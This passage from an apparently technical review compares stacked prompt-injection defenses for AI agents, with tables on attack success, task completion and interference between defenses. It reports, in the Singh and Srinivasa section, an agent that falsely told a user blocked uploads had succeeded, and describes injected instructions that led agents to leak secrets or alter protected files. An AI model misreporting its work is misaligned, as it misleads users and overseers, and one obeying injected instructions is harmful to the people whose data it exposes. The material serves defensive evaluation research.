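The repair to the four-defense stack kept a record of where in the tool's result each piece of cleaned text came from. It did not change the order of the defenses or their decisions to allow or block. Completion of harmless tasks rose from 5.0% to 35.0%, and none of the fixed attacks succeeded. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that preserving information restores useful work.

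Their full results also contain a simpler remedy, which is to leave out CommandSans:

| Version of the four-defense stack | Harmless tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Repaired | 35.0% | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| CommandSans removed | 57.5% | 45.4% | 0.4% |

Removing CommandSans recovered 21 harmless tasks, while the repair recovered 12. The only downside under the fixed attacks was one successful attack in 240 runs, too few to show a real loss of security. Nobody tested the three-defense version against attacks written for it, so CommandSans might still help against those. But an operator should try removing a defense before repairing its connections.

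Repairs to two other stacks had smaller effects. Harmless completion rose from 32.5% to 40.0% in one (three more tasks) and from 50.0% to 52.5% in the other (one more task). Some repairs failed altogether. For example, when one defense had deleted a value that the task required, keeping a record of the value's source did not restore it.

Chen and colleagues drew ten rules from these cases, such as keeping the original request available and protecting identifiers from rewriting. They added an eleventh for choosing stacks. They then asked OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to repair six two-defense stacks that they had not used to form the rules. They gave Codex only the defenses' source code in one condition, the code and the earlier cases in another, and the code and the rules in the third.

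| Version of the six stacks | Harmless tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7% | 60.1% |
| Repaired with source code only | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Repaired with source code and earlier cases | 91.7% | 78.8% |
| Repaired with source code and rules | 100.0% | 87.2% |

The rules also prevented some harmful repairs. One stack completed every harmless task before it was repaired. Codex's repair from source code alone reduced the completion rate to 71.4%, while its repair with the rules kept the rate at 100%.

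These gains were measured on only eight harmless tasks per stack, and some of the individual defenses had appeared in the cases the rules were based on. The test also can't show that the repairs preserved security, because no attack succeeded in any scored run, even with the original stacks. A repair that slightly weakened a defense could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Interference without shared errors

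Interference, like correlated errors, can make the product of separately measured miss rates wrong. Suppose defense A receives an attack x and, if it lets the attack through, passes on the text A(x) to defense B. Then

joint miss rate = P(A passes x) × P(B passes A(x), given that A passed x).

Multiplying the separate miss rates replaces the second factor with P(B passes x), but B never receives x. If A has rewritten, marked or shortened the text, B's miss rate on the original is the wrong number, even if the two defenses' errors are unrelated. Tests that give every defense the same text, like Yang's comparison of rules and LLM judges, can measure the correlation between errors but can't detect this effect.

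The same reasoning applies to harmless tasks. Alone, the defenses in the four-defense stack completed 67.5%, 72.5%, 57.5% and 72.5%, compared with 80.0% for the undefended agent. If each had independently spoiled its own share of tasks, the stack would have completed

80.0% × (67.5/80) × (72.5/80) × (57.5/80) × (72.5/80) ≈ 40%.

The actual figure was 5.0%. Independent losses would have halved the agent's useful output, and interference plausibly accounts for most of the remaining drop. Chen and colleagues didn't report results for the single defenses on Qwen-Max or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the same comparison isn't possible for those models.

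Interference between defenses can also help. Of 240 attacks, 32 succeeded against the undefended agent, 27 with delimiters alone and 10 with ToolFilter alone. If the two defenses worked independently, about 8 attacks would succeed against the pair, but only one did. The agent also completed more harmless tasks with both defenses than with ToolFilter alone (77.5% compared with 52.5%). Some of this improvement may be due to chance. Bounite and Iklassov found that changing only the random seed of the benchmark software moved an agent's attack success rate by up to 5 points. *DefenseComposer* also contains results that are hard to explain without run-to-run variation. For example, an agent with Spotlighting and CommandSans completed 20.0% of harmless tasks but 45.0% of attacked ones, although an attack shouldn't make a task easier.

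Because defenses affect one another, a test that removes one doesn't isolate its contribution. CommandSans reduced the number of harmless tasks completed by only three when used alone, but by 21 when added to the other three defenses. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, demonstrate the problem on a gateway that screens agents' tool calls and sends borderline inputs to a small model. Switching that model off changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on what the gateway did with the inputs the model would have judged. When the researchers instead kept the model and fixed its answer, the model could affect at most 152 decisions. They recommend reporting both tests. Of the 19 layered defenses they reviewed, 16 had been evaluated by removing or isolating components, and only one came with a full account of what happened to the inputs of a removed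 stage.

### Other tests of agent stacks

Singh and Srinivasa reached a similar conclusion with controls that mostly don't alter text. Their coding agent worked on small tasks, such as uploading a status report, while injected instructions told it to leak a secret or change a protected file. A guard checked each proposed action, and a sandbox blocked network access. Because the sandbox also blocked legitimate uploads, they added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends requests the guard has approved. The table shows the larger of their two main experiments, which had 300 runs.

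| Controls | Attacked runs with harm (of 36) | Harmless runs completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 | 24 |
| Guard, sandbox, mediator and content check | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm but also stopped every harmless task that needed the network. With the mediator, those tasks worked again, but some of the leaks also returned because the guard approved a request's destination without checking its contents. The added content check looked for complete lines from sensitive files, so it missed a secret sent without the rest of its line.

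In a follow-up test, a stricter check that accepted only exact approved messages blocked both attacks. It also blocked both harmless uploads because the agent had written a line break in a different form. The agent then told the user that the uploads had succeeded. Accepting equivalent forms let the harmless uploads through and still blocked the attacks. The follow-up ran each task only twice on one model, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't show how often it occurs.

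In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), teams of five agents ran a simulated nuclear control room while attackers sent them messages. Turning on all the guardrails lowered the attack success rate from 27.1% to 20.2% with GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 36.4% to 38.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With about 290 sessions in each condition, the rise could easily be due to chance, and the fall is of borderline statistical significance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails recognize dangerous actions only when the agents format their requests in a structured way, which Claude did less often. That would fit the differences between models in *DefenseComposer*, where the defenses also depended on how the model formatted its output.

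Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 attack sessions against four models. Fifty sessions defeated at least one model and none defeated all four, so they call the failures "nearly disjoint". But if the models failed independently at their individual rates of 8.7% to 12.1%, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one model and almost certainly none would defeat all four. The failures therefore look roughly independent, which is still far better than Yang's judges, whose misses overlapped heavily. With only one run per model and session, however, chance variation could hide some overlap.

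The order of defenses can matter even when developers build them into the model through training. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) applied pairs of these defenses one after the other. In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the later defense increased the risk that the earlier one was meant to reduce, and reversing the order sometimes changed the outcome. Each result comes from a single training run, so the count could change if the runs were repeated.

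The main conflicting result comes from a study of long-term memory, which *DefenseComposer* doesn't test. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) stacked four memory defenses on an assistant that answered questions about long conversations, with no attacks. The stack did not detectably reduce accuracy, and it increased token use by 4.5%, which equaled the sum of the individual defenses' increases. But the defenses had little opportunity to interfere, since two never blocked anything and a third blocked 3 of 750 conversation turns in each run. Answering questions also rarely requires the exact identifiers that Spotlighting damaged.

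Bhowmik did encounter one severe interaction while building the stack. Wrapping the defenses around one another left the filter for retrieved memories without access to the memory store, so the filter failed on every question. The program crashed, so Bhowmik noticed the fault and fixed it before the reported runs. If the filter had failed silently, the broken stack might have produced results that looked valid.
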